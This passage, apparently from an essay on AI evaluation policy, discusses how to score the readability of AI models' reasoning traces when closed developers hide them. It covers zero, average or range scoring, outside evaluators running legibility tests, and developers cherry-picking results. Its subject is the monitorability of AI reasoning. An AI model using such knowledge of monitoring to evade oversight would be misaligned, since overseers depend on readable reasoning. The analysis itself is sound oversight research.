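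Scoring hidden traces as zero creates the opposite incentive, but it is too harsh as a description of the model, because developers may hide traces for reasons unrelated to readability, such as to keep rivals from training on them. Filling in the average is fairer to a typical model, but it gives every developer with below-average traces a reason to withhold them. Reporting the range of possible scores avoids assuming either value. In the example, the range shows readers that the closed model deserves first place only if its true trace score is above 75%, which is unknown.

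Developers could provide some of the missing scores without publishing any traces. OpenAI already runs monitorability tests on its own models' reasoning. A developer could let an outside evaluator run a language detector or a legibility rater on its systems and release only the percentages, from which rivals would learn almost nothing about how the model reasons. The evaluator would have to choose the questions and the model version, because otherwise the developer could select a flattering result, as companies did on Arena.

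If even a few closed developers accepted such a test, staying out would do more harm to the others' reputations. Developers with the most readable traces would gain most from taking part, so readers could reasonably expect less readable traces from those that stayed out. The best of the remaining developers would then have a reason to join as well. This argument depends on buyers caring about the trace score, and a company that sells mainly on accuracy might never feel pressure to join.
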